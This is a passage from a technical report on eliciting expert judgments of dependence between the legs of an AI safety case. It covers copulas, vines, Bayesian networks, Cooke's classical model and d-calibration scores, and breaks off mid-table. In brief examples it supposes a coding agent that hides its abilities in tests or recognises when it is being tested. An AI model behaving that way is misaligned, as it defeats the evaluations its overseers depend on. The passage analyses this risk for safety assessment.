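Correlation has a larger effect on the joint probability when there are more legs. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* gives an example with ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent and one in ten if they are perfectly correlated.

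Three legs have three pairs. Let *Z* be how readily the coding agent does harm of its own accord, which is the quantity behind the propensity leg. Suppose a reviewer thinks about each pair separately:

- *X* and *Y* have a correlation of 0.8, because a weak red team would underestimate both.
- *X* and *Z* have a correlation of 0.8, because an agent with bad intentions might hide its abilities in tests.
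- *Y* and *Z* have a correlation of 0, because the reviewer sees no reason for gaps in the filters to go with bad intentions.

Each judgment sounds reasonable, but all three cannot be true. To see why, put the quantities on a scale where each has variance 1, and consider the sum *Y* + *Z* − 2*X*. Its variance is the sum of the squared weights, plus twice the product of weights and correlation for each pair:

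$$1 + 1 + 4 + 2(0) - 4(0.8) - 4(0.8) = -0.4$$

A variance is an average of squares, so it can't be negative. A table of correlations is therefore possible only if it gives no weighted sum of the quantities a negative variance. Statisticians call such a table positive semi-definite. If two of the correlations among three quantities are 0.8, the third must be between 0.28 and 1.

Even coherent answers about pairs do not determine how likely all three legs are to fail. If each leg has a 5% chance of failing and each pair has a 0.725% chance of failing together, the chance that all three fail could be anything from 0 to 0.725%. A normal copula gives about 0.18%, but the experts did not estimate that figure themselves.

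### Vines and nonparametric Bayesian networks

Bedford and Cooke (2001), in *Vines*, avoid contradictions by changing which correlations the expert gives. A vine is a stack of diagrams. In the bottom diagram, lines join some of the quantities in pairs, and the expert gives an ordinary correlation for each line. Each line becomes a point in the next diagram up, where a new line stands for a conditional correlation, which is the correlation between two quantities when the value of another is known. For the three legs, the reviewer would give the correlations between *X* and *Y*, between *X* and *Z*, and between *Y* and *Z* given *X*.

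If the copulas are normal, the missing correlation follows from these:

$$r_{YZ} = r_{XY}\,r_{XZ} + r_{YZ|X}\sqrt{(1-r_{XY}^2)(1-r_{XZ}^2)}$$

The square root scales the conditional correlation to the range that the other two correlations allow, so any value between −1 and 1 gives a possible answer. Bedford and Cooke prove that this holds for any number of quantities, and that every valid table of correlations corresponds to exactly one set of such choices.

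Our reviewer, who saw no reason for *Y* and *Z* to be related, probably meant that nothing links them except their connection with *X*. That is a conditional correlation of 0, and the formula then gives an ordinary correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The ordinary correlation can also be much lower than the conditional one. In an example from Bedford and Cooke, the middle quantity has correlations of 0.6 and −0.7 with the other two, whose conditional correlation is 0.8. The ordinary correlation between those two is only 0.04, even though they are strongly related once the value of the middle one is known.

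Vines also allow a different copula for each pair. *Sampling from Conditional Distributions of Simplified Vines* (2025) describes the limits of using a single copula for three or more quantities. A normal copula has no tail dependence, and a Student *t* copula has the same tail dependence at both ends. Archimedean copulas, such as the Clayton and Gumbel, treat every pair alike. With a vine, an analyst could use a reverse Clayton copula for *X* and *Y* and a normal one for *X* and *Z*.

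A vine on ten quantities needs 45 judgments, one for each pair, and some are conditional on up to eight other quantities. A nonparametric Bayesian network needs fewer. It is a diagram of arrows between quantities. Each arrow has a rank correlation, conditional where necessary, and a missing arrow means that two quantities are independent once certain others are known. For the coding agent, a reviewer could draw arrows from *X* to *Y* and from *X* to *Z* and give only two correlations. "Nonparametric" means that the marginals can have any shape.

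In *Structured Expert Elicitation of Dependence Between River Tributaries Using Nonparametric Bayesian Networks*, Rongen, Morales-Nápoles and colleagues (2025) used a nonparametric Bayesian network when they asked experts about flooding on the tributaries of the Meuse. Their software shows the expert the conditional probabilities that each correlation implies and prevents the expert from entering an impossible value. Morales, Kurowicka and Roelen instead derive the conditional rank correlations from conditional probabilities that experts state, and they apply the method to aviation safety.

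These networks use normal copulas, and Rongen and colleagues acknowledge that their model therefore could not represent tail dependence. In our example, such a network would turn the 70% into a joint probability of 0.015, even if the table of correlations were coherent and the expert believed that the true figure was 0.030.

### Asking about smaller and smaller corners

An analyst can also do without a family of copulas. In *Sequential Refined Partitioning for probabilistic dependence assessment* (2018), the expert judges how much probability lies in different parts of the square, starting with the question about medians and moving step by step into the tail. For our two legs, the reviewer would answer four questions:

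1. If *X* is above its median, how likely is *Y* to be above its median?
2. If *X* is in its worst 5%, how likely is *Y* to be above its median?
3. If *Y* is in its worst 5%, how likely is *X* to be above its median?
4. If *X* is in its worst 5%, how likely is *Y* to be in its worst 5%?

Each question asks the expert to suppose only one thing. Before each question, a short calculation called a linear programme finds the lowest and highest answers that fit the earlier answers, and the analyst explains this range to the expert. If the reviewer answers 70%, then 90% and 90%, the next and last answer cannot exceed 90%, because *Y* is at or below its median in one in ten of the cases where *X* is extreme. If the reviewer then says 40%, the joint probability is 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02. That lies between the values for the normal and Gumbel copulas, and nobody had to choose either copula. The analyst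 can go on to the worst 1% in the same way.

The method fills the rest of the square by making the copula as close to independence as the answers allow, which spreads the probability evenly within each rectangle. This minimum information rule gives a complete distribution whenever the expert stops, but stopping early can make the result too optimistic when the legs are alternatives to one another. If the reviewer answers only the question about medians, the 0.35 spreads evenly over the upper right quarter of the square. The worst corner takes up a hundredth of that quarter, so it gets 0.0035. That is less than a quarter of the normal copula's figure and only slightly above the 0.0025 that independence would give.

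The paper's worked example concerns terrorism insurance. Sixteen experts judged how many attacks there would be in Central Asia and in Western Europe in 2017, and one specialist then answered six questions about the dependence between the two numbers. The specialist's printed answers are inconsistent. Given more than 199 attacks in Central Asia, the chance of more than 197 in Western Europe is 2.5%, but the chance of more than 225 is 4%, which is impossible because any number above 225 is also above 197. The method is meant to prevent such answers, so there may be a misprint. As printed, the example shows how the questions work but is poor evidence that the safeguards against impossible answers work.

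### Giving the shared cause its own variable

All these methods describe how two quantities move together, but not why. Werner and colleagues describe another approach, which adds variables from outside the model to explain the dependence. In their example, a manager wants to know the total cost of a project whose activities have related costs. If the costs are related because environmental conditions affect several activities, the manager can add those conditions to the model and may then be able to treat the remaining uncertainties as independent.

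For the coding agent, let *S* be whether the red team was weak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this has a probability of 0.1. If the red team was weak, each leg has a 23% chance of failing, and otherwise each has a 3% chance. The overall chance that a leg fails is 0.1 × 0.23 + 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.05, as before. If nothing else links the legs, then

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = \sum_s P(s)\,P(A|s)\,P(B|s) = 0.1 \times 0.23^2 + 0.9 \times 0.03^2 \approx 0.0061$$

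which is about two and a half times the independent figure. No set of answers between 0 and 1 can be incoherent here, and the reviewer never has to state a correlation. Another leg needs only two more judgments, one for a weak red team and one for a good one, and the chance that all the legs fail follows without any choice of copula. The earlier method of listing reasons why the inability leg failed also used causes, but it started from one leg's failure and had to begin again for each pair.

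A shared-cause model and a normal copula can also give very different results when the legs get stronger. In the earlier example, a single cause with a probability of 0.005 defeats both legs, and each leg has a 5% chance of failing in total. If one leg fails, the other fails with a probability of about 14%. Now suppose the developer removes most of the separate causes of failure but not the shared one, so that each leg has a 1% chance of failing. The conditional probability rises to about 50%, because the shared cause now accounts for half of each leg's failures. A normal copula that matches the 14% figure would instead predict a fall to about 5%. A reviewer who believes the danger comes from a rare shared cause, such as a model that recognises when it is being tested, should therefore not accept a normal copula, even if it fits the answers about ordinary cases well.

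The weak point, as with the list of reasons, is that everyone may overlook a shared cause. Werner and colleagues note that in some risk analyses the causes are too varied to model one by one, so analysts represent them with a single common-cause term. Someone still has to judge the size of that term.

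## How does Cooke's classical model score experts, and can it score judgments of dependence?

Copulas and shared-cause models turn an expert's answers into a joint probability, but the accuracy of that probability depends on the accuracy of the answers. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to test experts and weight them by their results, and set it out in full in 1991. He called it the classical model because it uses hypothesis tests from classical statistics. Analysts have since used it in more than a hundred expert panels, on subjects from nuclear accidents to volcanoes.

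The experts answer two sets of questions. Target questions are the ones the analyst needs answered and cannot look up. Seed questions come from the same field and have answers that the analyst knows or will soon learn, but the experts don't know. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes in which nine experts answered 13 seed questions and 41 target questions. Some seed questions were about the 2006 commercial fish catch, for which government agencies had not yet published figures. Some target questions were about what the catch would have been if the species had never arrived.

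For each question, the expert gives three numbers, the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. An expert who gives 10, 20 and 40 million pounds for the catch believes there is a 5% chance that the true value is below 10 million, a 50% chance that it is below 20 million, and a 95% chance that it is below 40 million. The three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals, and for every question the expert claims that the truth falls into these intervals with probabilities 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05.

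### The calibration score

The seed questions test that claim. The analyst counts the share of true answers that fell into each interval, writes the four shares as *s* and the four claimed probabilities as *p*, and measures the mismatch:

$$I(s,p) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

This is zero when the shares match the claim exactly. With *N* seed questions, the calibration score is

$$\text{Cal} = P\big(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N \cdot I(s,p)\big)$$

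where χ²₃ is a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom (three because the fourth share follows from the others). The score is a p-value. It is roughly the chance that an expert whose probabilities were right would do at least this badly through bad luck. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

Suppose two experts, Ines and Karl, each give 90% ranges for ten seed questions. Five of the true answers fall outside Ines's ranges, and one falls outside Karl's.

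| Where the truth fell | Claimed probability | Ines's share | Ines's term in *I* | Karl's share | Karl's term in *I* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% value | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.538 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 5% and 50% | 0.45 | 0.3 | −0.122 | 0.5 | 0.053 |
| Between 50% and 95% | 0.45 | 0.2 | −0.162 | 0.4 | −0.047 |
| Above the 95% value | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.277 | 0.1 | 0.069 |
| *I*(*s*, *p*) | | | 0.531 | | 0.075 |
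| 2 × 10 × *I* | | | 10.6 | | 1.50 |
| Calibration score | | | 0.014 | | 0.68 |

Ines's score is low because she was overconfident, as most experts are. The same shares on twenty questions would be stronger evidence against her, and her score would drop to about 0.0001.

Small differences between scores mean little. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, note that nobody can score more than 0.83 on ten questions, because ten answers cannot split into shares of 0.05 and 0.45. They also compare two imaginary experts who gave identical answers, except that four of one expert's medians exactly equalled the true values. The model counts a true value equal to the median as below it, so this expert's shares became lopsided and the score fell from 0.83 to 0.39, although the answers were better. The test statistic also does not follow the chi-square distribution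 closely with only ten questions. Hanea and Nane therefore advise treating any score above about 0.05 as good.

The calibration score also ignores how far off an answer was. A true value just above the expert's 95th percentile counts the same as one a hundred times larger.

### The information score

An expert can do fairly well on calibration while giving almost no information. If Karl's ranges were so wide that every true answer fell inside them, with half the answers on each side of his medians, his calibration score would still be 0.55. The classical model therefore has a second score that rewards experts for giving narrower ranges.

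The analyst spreads the expert's probability evenly within each of the four intervals and measures how far the result is from a flat distribution over the whole plausible range. That range runs from the lowest to the highest value that any expert gave, stretched by 10% at each end. (For a seed question it must also include the truth.) If *r* is the share of the range that each interval takes up, the information score for the question is

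$$I(p,r) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{r_i}$$

and the expert's overall score is the average over the questions. Take a percentage, with a range from 0 to 100. An expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, and one who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55. Hanea and Nane show that the score is not simply a measure of width, since answers of 15, 17 and 75 also score 1.15. That expert's 90% range is three times as wide as the first one's, but it packs 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

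### Weights and the cut-off

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and it is zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. Suppose Ines has an information score of 1.8 and Karl 0.9. Her product is 0.025 and his is 0.61, so without a cut-off she would get 4% of the weight and he would get 96%. With a calibration cut-off of 0.05, he would get all of it. Calibration affects the weights more than information does because it varies over many orders of magnitude within a panel, while information usually varies by a factor of about three.

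The cut-off is there to encourage honest answers. Cooke proved that, over many questions, experts get the highest expected weight by stating what they believe, and the proof requires a cut-off above zero. The proof does not determine where the cut-off should be. Analysts usually try each expert's calibration score as the cut-off, combine the experts who remain, and score each combination on the seed questions as if it were another expert. They keep the cut-off that gives the best result. Cooke (2016) stresses in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* that an expert with zero weight has not been thrown out, because the remaining experts usually cover what that person knew.

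The Great Lakes study shows how harsh the weighting can be. The table lists four of the nine experts and two ways of combining the judgments of all nine. The information scores in the table are for the target questions, but the weights use the information scores for the seed questions.

| | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 6 | 0.454 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Expert 2 | 0.097 | 1.01 | 0.35 |
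| Expert 5 | 0.0007 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Expert 9 | 0.000000002 | 2.34 | 0 |
| All nine, weighted equally | 0.044 | 0.28 | |
| All nine, weighted by performance | 0.928 | 0.42 | |

Expert 9 was the most informative of the nine and by far the worst calibrated. Only two experts got any weight.

The analyst then takes the weighted average of the experts' distributions. Averaging their quantiles is easier, but it works badly when experts disagree. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, give an example in which one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives a range of 5 to 6, which neither expert believes. In 18 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, combinations made this way had a calibration score below 0.05.

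Hanea and Nane's warning about small differences points to a weakness in the weights. If scores of 0.39 and 0.83 are equally good, the difference should not affect the weights, but an expert who scores 0.83 gets more than twice the weight of an equally informative expert who scores 0.39.

### How well performance weights have worked

Most experts fail the calibration test. Of the 320 experts in the 33 studies, only 87 scored above 0.05, more than half scored below 0.005, and about a third scored below 0.0001. In about a fifth of the studies, no expert passed. When a whole panel is badly calibrated, the model can give all the weight to the best of a bad group. Hanea and Nane think equal weights are a much better choice in that case.

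Performance weighting looks very good when we score the combinations on the same questions that set the weights. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) covers 45 panels with 521 experts. The performance-weighted combination beat both the equally weighted one and the best single expert in 27 panels, and was identical to the best expert in 15 more. Equal weights came first in only one. But a method will naturally look good on the data it was fitted to, and the answers to the target questions rarely become known. The true values were later observed in only two of the 45 panels.

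Researchers therefore use cross-validation, which sets the weights on some of the seed questions and scores the combinations on the rest. Several early studies left out one question at a time, which is biased against performance weights. If an expert did badly on the question left out, their record on the others looks better, so they get extra weight on the question they got wrong.

Researchers have also disagreed about the scores. Cooke compared those that Lin and Cheng published in 2008 with those in the Delft database and found little resemblance between them. He also found errors in the code that Flandoli and colleagues used in 2011. Correcting them did not always help his own method, performance weighting. For a panel on Vesuvius, the original code gave a combined score of 0.377 for performance weights and 0.365 for equal weights, while the corrected code gave 0.231 and 0.380.

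The largest cross-validation is by Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, who used 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. They set the weights on 80% of the questions in each study and tested them on the other 20%. For a study with ten questions, they averaged the results over all 45 ways of choosing eight. Performance weights had a higher combined score (calibration times information) than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result at least this strong would be less than one in five million. On average, the combined score was 1.63 times as high with performance weights.

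Performance weights scored better than equal weights on information but slightly worse on calibration. Their average calibration score on the test questions was 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5, so neither figure is bad. The gain therefore comes from narrower ranges that are still about right. That is valuable if the decision depends on a best estimate, but less so for a safety case, where the main worry is that the ranges are already too narrow. The gain also depends on having at least one very good expert. The ratio was 2.1 in studies where the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, and 1.2 in the others.

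Cooke and colleagues also report that performance weights make point forecasts 65% better, but most of that gain comes from combining the experts' whole distributions instead of averaging their medians. Their benchmark, the plain average of the medians, had a typical error 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted combination, which is an error reduction of about 39%, not 65%. Combining whole distributions with equal weights already achieves a ratio of 1.46 against the same benchmark, so the weights themselves account for a factor of only about 1.13. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, adds that errors in expert point forecasts have such fat tails that their averages may never converge.

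Weighting experts would be pointless if they differed only by luck. To test this, Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel. If luck were the explanation, the shuffled panels should have resembled the real ones, but the two differed far more than chance would explain (p-values between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹²). So some experts are better than others at this. However, *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) finds that the choice of question affects the results more than the choice of expert.

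In the newest comparison, *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025) tested whether the conclusion depends on the chi-square test. They re-scored 6,864 estimates from the same 49 studies with five measures of accuracy, four of which take account of where in an interval the truth fell. Performance weights gave more accurate combinations than equal weights under four of the five measures, including the chi-square test. The exception was the continuous ranked probability score, which is insensitive to answers that are consistently too high or too low. The analysis changed the measure but not the questions, so it does not overturn the cross-validation result that equal weights were slightly better calibrated.

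Cooke is an author of nearly all these analyses. The data are public, so others can repeat them.

### Why these scores say nothing about dependence

Suppose Ines and Karl give the same quantiles for men's heights and for men's weights, but Ines thinks height and weight are unrelated and Karl thinks their correlation is 0.9. Their calibration and information scores will be identical, because both scores are based on the quantiles for each quantity separately.

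The calibration score also assumes that the seed questions are independent. Cooke and Goossens say that the decision maker wants this independence from the expert, and that nobody has elicited it. The assumption looks doubtful in a study of property risk whose seeds were office rents in four Dutch cities over four quarters. Only four of the 16 true values were above the median of the equally weighted combination, which got a calibration score of 0.056. Rents in four cities of one small country probably move together, so the twelve low values may reflect a single surprise.

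One version of the classical model handles yes/no events, which is closer to what a reviewer of the legs of a safety argument would need. The expert sorts events into bins, such as "about 10% likely", and the analyst checks how many in each bin happened. Hanea and Nane report that this version needs many more seed questions than the usual one, and that analysts have rarely used it. It still scores each event separately, so it does not score judgments of dependence between events.

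An analyst also can't assume that experts who judge single quantities well will judge dependence well. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which the two skills were negatively related, while Rongen and colleagues, in their work on the Meuse, cite an experiment in which they usually went together. They conclude that dependence needs its own score.

### The d-calibration score

In 2013, Oswaldo Morales-Nápoles and Daniël Worm proposed a score for judgments of dependence. The analyst asks the expert for correlations the analyst already knows, then measures how close the expert's whole correlation matrix is to the true one.

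Comparing a single summary number for each matrix, such as the determinant, is not a reliable way to score an expert's correlations. The determinant is 1 when the quantities are all uncorrelated and 0 when some of them fix another exactly. Morales Nápoles gives an example in *Measuring Experts' performance in assessing dependence*, where the true correlations among three quantities are 0.91, 0.52 and 0.80. An expert who says 0, 0 and −0.99 is wrong about all three, but the two matrices have about the same determinant.

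The d-calibration score uses the Hellinger distance instead. This measures how little two probability distributions overlap, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap at all. For two normal copulas with correlation matrices *R*₁ and *R*₂, it is

$$d_H(R_1,R_2) = \sqrt{1 - \frac{|R_1|^{1/4}\,|R_2|^{1/4}}{\left|\tfrac12 R_1 + \tfrac12 R_2\right|^{1/2}}}$$

where the bars stand for determinants. The expert's score is 1 minus the distance between their matrix and the true one:

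$$d\text{Cal} = 1 - d_H(R_{\text{true}}, R_{\text{expert}})$$

With two quantities, the determinant is 1 minus the square of the correlation. Suppose that the true correlation is 0.6 and the expert says 0.3. The determinants are 0.64 and 0.91. The average of the two matrices has a correlation of 0.45 and a determinant of 0.7975. Then

$$d_H = \sqrt{1 - \frac{(0.64 \times 0.91)^{1/4}}{0.7975^{1/2}}} = \sqrt{1 - \frac{0.874}{0.893}} \approx 0.15$$

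and the score is 0.85. Other answers give:

| Expert's answer, when the truth is 0.6 | d-calibration score |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 0.75 |
| −0.6 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 0.33 |

When the true correlation is 0.6, an expert who says 0.9 scores lower than one who says 0. This follows from a result by Rongen and colleagues, who prove that if the true correlation matrix is not degenerate, a score can approach 0 only if the determinant of the expert's matrix does, which means the expert is claiming a nearly perfect relationship. They also prove that only the exact matrix scores 1, and that a score close to 1 guarantees that every correlation in the matrix is close to the truth. But for a safety case whose legs are alternatives, understating dependence is the dangerous mistake, and the score penalizes it only lightly. With a normal copula, the expert who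 says 0 underestimates the chance that both quantities are in their worst 5% by a factor of about six, and still scores 0.75.

A score of 0.75 on a single pair is also easy to get by guessing. If the truth is 0.6, someone who picks a number at random between 0 and 1 will score at least 0.75 about 86% of the time. High scores are much harder to get by guessing when there are more quantities. Rongen and colleagues generated random networks over nine quantities, with no negative correlations on the arrows, and found that 95% scored below 0.15, which they used as the pass mark. That mark applies only to nine quantities and to guesses generated in that way, so each new study needs its own.

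Analysts can use the scores as weights and average the experts' correlation matrices, which always gives a valid matrix. But the scores are so close together that the weights barely differ. If the true correlation is 0.6, an expert who answers 0.5 gets 56% of the weight and one who answers 0 gets 44%. Rongen and colleagues tried scoring experts by likelihood instead, meaning how probable each expert's matrix makes the observed data. With nine quantities, this would have given almost all the weight to one expert. They think a cut-off is needed to exclude poor experts, but say no generally suitable level is known yet.

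The score needs a true correlation matrix for quantities as close as possible to the ones the analyst cares about, so someone must have measured all those quantities together many times. Rongen and colleagues could calculate the score because gauges had recorded the flow of the Meuse's tributaries during 106 floods. Even then, the "true" matrix is an estimate. A correlation of 0.6 from 106 observations has a standard error of about 0.06, so an expert who knew the real value would usually still score a few hundredths below the maximum. In practice, the formula also assumes normal copulas, so judging tail dependence correctly doesn't raise an expert's score.

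It does not directly apply to legs that either hold or fail. The Hellinger distance is more general, so an analyst could apply it to the four possible outcomes for two legs (both hold, both fail, or only one fails). With the coding agent's legs at 5% each and P(B|A) at 14.5%, a reviewer who calls the legs independent would score 0.97, taking the score as one minus the distance. If the legs always failed together, the reviewer would have underestimated the chance of both failing by a factor of twenty and would still score 0.75. The distance has the same flaw as the quadrant question, since it mostly reflects the likely outcome that both legs hold.

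## How accurate are people when the true correlation is known?

Researchers can score a judgment of dependence only if they know the right answer, so they have tested people on quantities that have already been measured together many times, such as height and weight, share prices, or the flow of neighbouring rivers. There are only a few such experiments, and many of the participants were students. Some participants gave estimates close to the true values, while others would have been more accurate if they had assumed the quantities were unrelated.

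### Students and share prices

In November 1997, Clemen and Reilly asked 58 business students, only 14 of whom had worked in the securities industry, about the monthly returns on three pairs of investments. The students saw the distribution of returns on each investment but no plot of a pair's returns together, because Clemen and Reilly wanted to test what the students knew and not how well they read a chart. For each pair, the students stated the correlation and answered a concordance question and a conditional quantile question. Clemen and Reilly converted the answers into correlations and compared them with 20 years of data. The table shows the results for the directly stated correlations.

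| Pair | True correlation | Average answer | Average error of one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 and Dow Jones | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Chrysler and an index of car companies | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| Chrysler and the drug company Eli Lilly | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

The other two kinds of question gave almost the same errors, so the overall average error was 0.24 or 0.25 whichever way Clemen and Reilly asked.

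On average, the students put the three pairs in the right order, but an error of 0.24 is large for this task. Someone who knew nothing about the companies and always answered 0.74 would have had an average error of 0.26. That comparison is a little unfair to the students, since 0.74 is the best constant answer and nobody could have known it beforehand. The students' average answers were much more accurate, with errors of 0.14, 0.12 and 0.08, so about half of a typical student's error was scatter that cancelled out across people.

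Clemen and colleagues followed this pilot with two more elaborate experiments on six kinds of question. According to Werner and colleagues, the participants were MBA students with some training in statistics, and the pairs they judged included height and weight, and shares and share indices. Asking for the correlation directly gave the most accurate answers, which also varied least from person to person and were not especially prone to mathematical inconsistency. Concordance questions gave reasonably accurate answers that were rarely impossible. Conditional probability questions ranked fourth for accuracy and among the worst for coherence. Joint probability questions were the least accurate, and the correlations implied by the answers were often outside the possible range.

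Converting answers into correlations can magnify errors, which may explain part of this ranking. Suppose two quantities are unrelated and the analyst asks about their medians. An expert who gives a conditional probability of 0.6 instead of 0.5 implies a correlation of 0.31. One who gives a joint probability of 0.35 instead of 0.25 implies a correlation of 0.59, and a joint probability above 0.5 is impossible. An error of 0.1 in a directly stated correlation stays 0.1. Conversion can't explain the whole ranking, though, because concordance uses the same formula as conditional probability and gave more accurate answers.

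Researchers have disagreed about how well people can state correlations. Werner and colleagues cite a 1982 study by Gokhale and Press as evidence that even trained statisticians struggle to do so when looking at a scatterplot, while Clemen and Reilly cite it as evidence that people with statistical training can do so reasonably well. Werner and colleagues also list the 1997 pilot among the studies in which direct correlation was the most accurate method, but the three methods tied in that study, and Clemen and Reilly did not claim that any was better.

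Clemen and colleagues found that experience with the quantities helped somewhat, as did training in the method. Averaging one person's answers to several kinds of question could help too. Winkler and Clemen (2004), in *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, compared this with averaging across people and found that adding people generally reduced the error much more than adding methods. This is probably because one person's answers share that person's mistaken beliefs, however the analyst words the questions. Winkler and Clemen also found that averaging only the most accurate people's answers reduced the error considerably. Some of that gain is automatic if the same questions are used to pick those people and to measure the improvement.

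Researchers can also avoid asking for joint probabilities, which are difficult to judge, by having people choose between bets. Werner and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment in which Abbas, Budescu and Gu used this method with graduate students to elicit judgments about height and weight. One bet pays if a randomly chosen student is below the median height. The other pays the same amount if the student is below the 75th percentile for height and also below some weight *w*. The analyst adjusts *w* until the participant has no preference, which implies that the participant gives both bets a 50% chance of paying. If height and weight were independent, *w* would be at about the 67th percentile, because 0.75 × 0.67 ≈ 0.5. If taller students were always heavier, *w* would be at the median. The researchers judged the method sensible in both difficulty and accuracy.

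### Asking how news would change a belief

Experts can also reveal a correlation by saying how learning one quantity would change their view of another. Revie, Bedford and Walls (2010), in *Evaluation of elicitation methods to quantify Bayes linear models*, compared five ways of eliciting covariance, which is a correlation multiplied by the standard deviations of the two quantities. Their participants knew basic statistics and judged three pairs: the life expectancies of men and women in the same country, the heights and weights of male students, and the times that vehicles run before failing. Werner and colleagues summarize the results for four of the methods:

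- **Direct correlation.** The expert states the strength of the link.
- **Direct calculation.** The expert says how much their estimate of one quantity would rise if the other turned out higher. This gives the slope of a line, and the slope times the variance of the other quantity is the covariance.
- **Adjusted expectation.** The expert learns the true value of one quantity and gives a new best estimate of the other.
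- **Adjusted uncertainty.** The expert learns the true value of one quantity and says how uncertain they still are about the other.

Direct calculation was the most accurate. Direct correlation and adjusted expectation performed about equally well. Adjusted uncertainty was less accurate, and it was the only method to produce incoherent answers. Many participants' answers with this method implied a zero or negative correlation, although all the true correlations were positive. Werner and colleagues also report that over 15% of the responses were inconsistent, but they don't make clear which methods those came from or how "inconsistent" differs from "incoherent".

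Adjusted uncertainty goes wrong because even a moderate correlation only slightly narrows the range an expert should give. If two quantities have a correlation *r*, learning one shrinks the standard deviation of the other to a fraction √(1 − *r*²) of its former size. With a correlation of 0.5, that fraction is 0.87, so a range of 40 kg for a man's weight should narrow only to about 35 kg once we know his height. An expert who thinks the range would barely change implies a correlation near zero, and one who thinks it would widen gives an impossible answer.

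The two more successful updating methods have simple counterparts for the legs of a safety case. If we code a leg's failure as 1 and its success as 0, its expected value is its probability of failure. Adjusted expectation then becomes the conditional probability question, P(B|A). Direct calculation becomes the difference between P(B|A) and the probability that the safeguards leg fails when the inability leg holds.

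### Fourteen people and two pollution models

*Experimental results about the assessments of conditional rank correlations by experts* (Morales-Nápoles, Hanea and Worm, 2014) describes a pilot from December 2011 in which participants judged a whole network of related quantities, which none of the experiments above required. The participants were nine graduate students and five researchers in the Netherlands, all with some background in statistics or research. They judged how sulphur dioxide emissions from five groups of power plants related to one another and to the concentration of fine particles at a monitoring site in Alabama.

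The researchers fitted Model 1 to real data, and for Model 2 they changed the sizes of the correlations and made one negative. Each model had seven correlations to estimate, some conditional on other quantities. Half the participants answered conditional probability questions about Model 1 and gave correlations and ratios of correlations for Model 2, and the other half did the reverse. The conditional probability questions were framed as frequencies, such as how many of the simulated months with above-median emissions from one group of plants also had above-median pollution. Later questions added conditions, up to five at once.

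The researchers sent participants both data sets a week before the workshop, so anyone who computed the correlations beforehand could have given almost exact answers. The errors suggest that few did. The table also gives the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for a perfect match and underlies the d-calibration score. The last column shows the distance for someone who answered that no two quantities were related, calculated from the true correlations that Morales-Nápoles and colleagues report.

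| Model and kind of question | Average error in a correlation | Average distance from the truth | Distance if "nothing is related" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, conditional probabilities | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Model 1, correlations and ratios | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Model 2, conditional probabilities | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Model 2, correlations and ratios | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

The error of 0.23 was significantly lower than the other three errors, which did not differ significantly from one another. But this advantage disappears if we compare whole matrices. Three of the seven people who gave ratios for Model 1 came very close to the truth (distances of 0.13, 0.25 and 0.29), while two were far away (0.88 and 0.91). Expert G, the closest, was about as accurate as an estimate from a rather unlucky sample of 300 observations.

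In every row, the average participant was further from the truth than an assumption of independence. Seven of the 14 participants did better than that assumption on Model 1, and only three clearly did better on Model 2. This is partly because the Hellinger distance penalizes claiming a very strong correlation more than missing a moderate one. Still, most of these participants had a week with the data and a half-day workshop, and their answers were little or no better than assuming independence.

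The pilot also tested whether people who are good at judging single quantities are good at judging dependence. For single quantities, Cooke's classical model gave Expert A 93% of the weight in one group and Expert F all the weight in the other. Expert A was further from the true correlations than the group's average on both models. Expert F's distance was 0.88 on Model 1, the second worst in the group, and 0.91 on Model 2, the worst. Rongen and colleagues cite this pilot for the view that the two skills usually go together, but its scores don't support that. Within the four sets of seven answers, the rank correlation between the two skills ranges from −0.32 to 0.21, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few people.

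### Did weighting help?

Morales-Nápoles and colleagues report that weighting participants by their d-calibration scores gave better results than weighting them equally. In the two groups, the score of the combined matrix rose from 0.74 to 0.76 and from 0.66 to 0.95 on Model 1, and from 0.37 to 0.52 and from 0.37 to 0.60 on Model 2. However, they used the same true matrix to set the weights, choose the cut-off and score the result. One possible cut-off leaves only the best participant, so the weighted result can never score worse than that person. On Model 2, the chosen cut-off left only the best participant in each group, so the weighted result was one person's matrix, selected using the true matrix.

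Everyone worked on both models, so we can do a crude cross-validation by picking each group's best participant on one model and checking how they did on the other.

| Model used to pick | Best participant | Their score on the other model | Equal weights on the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
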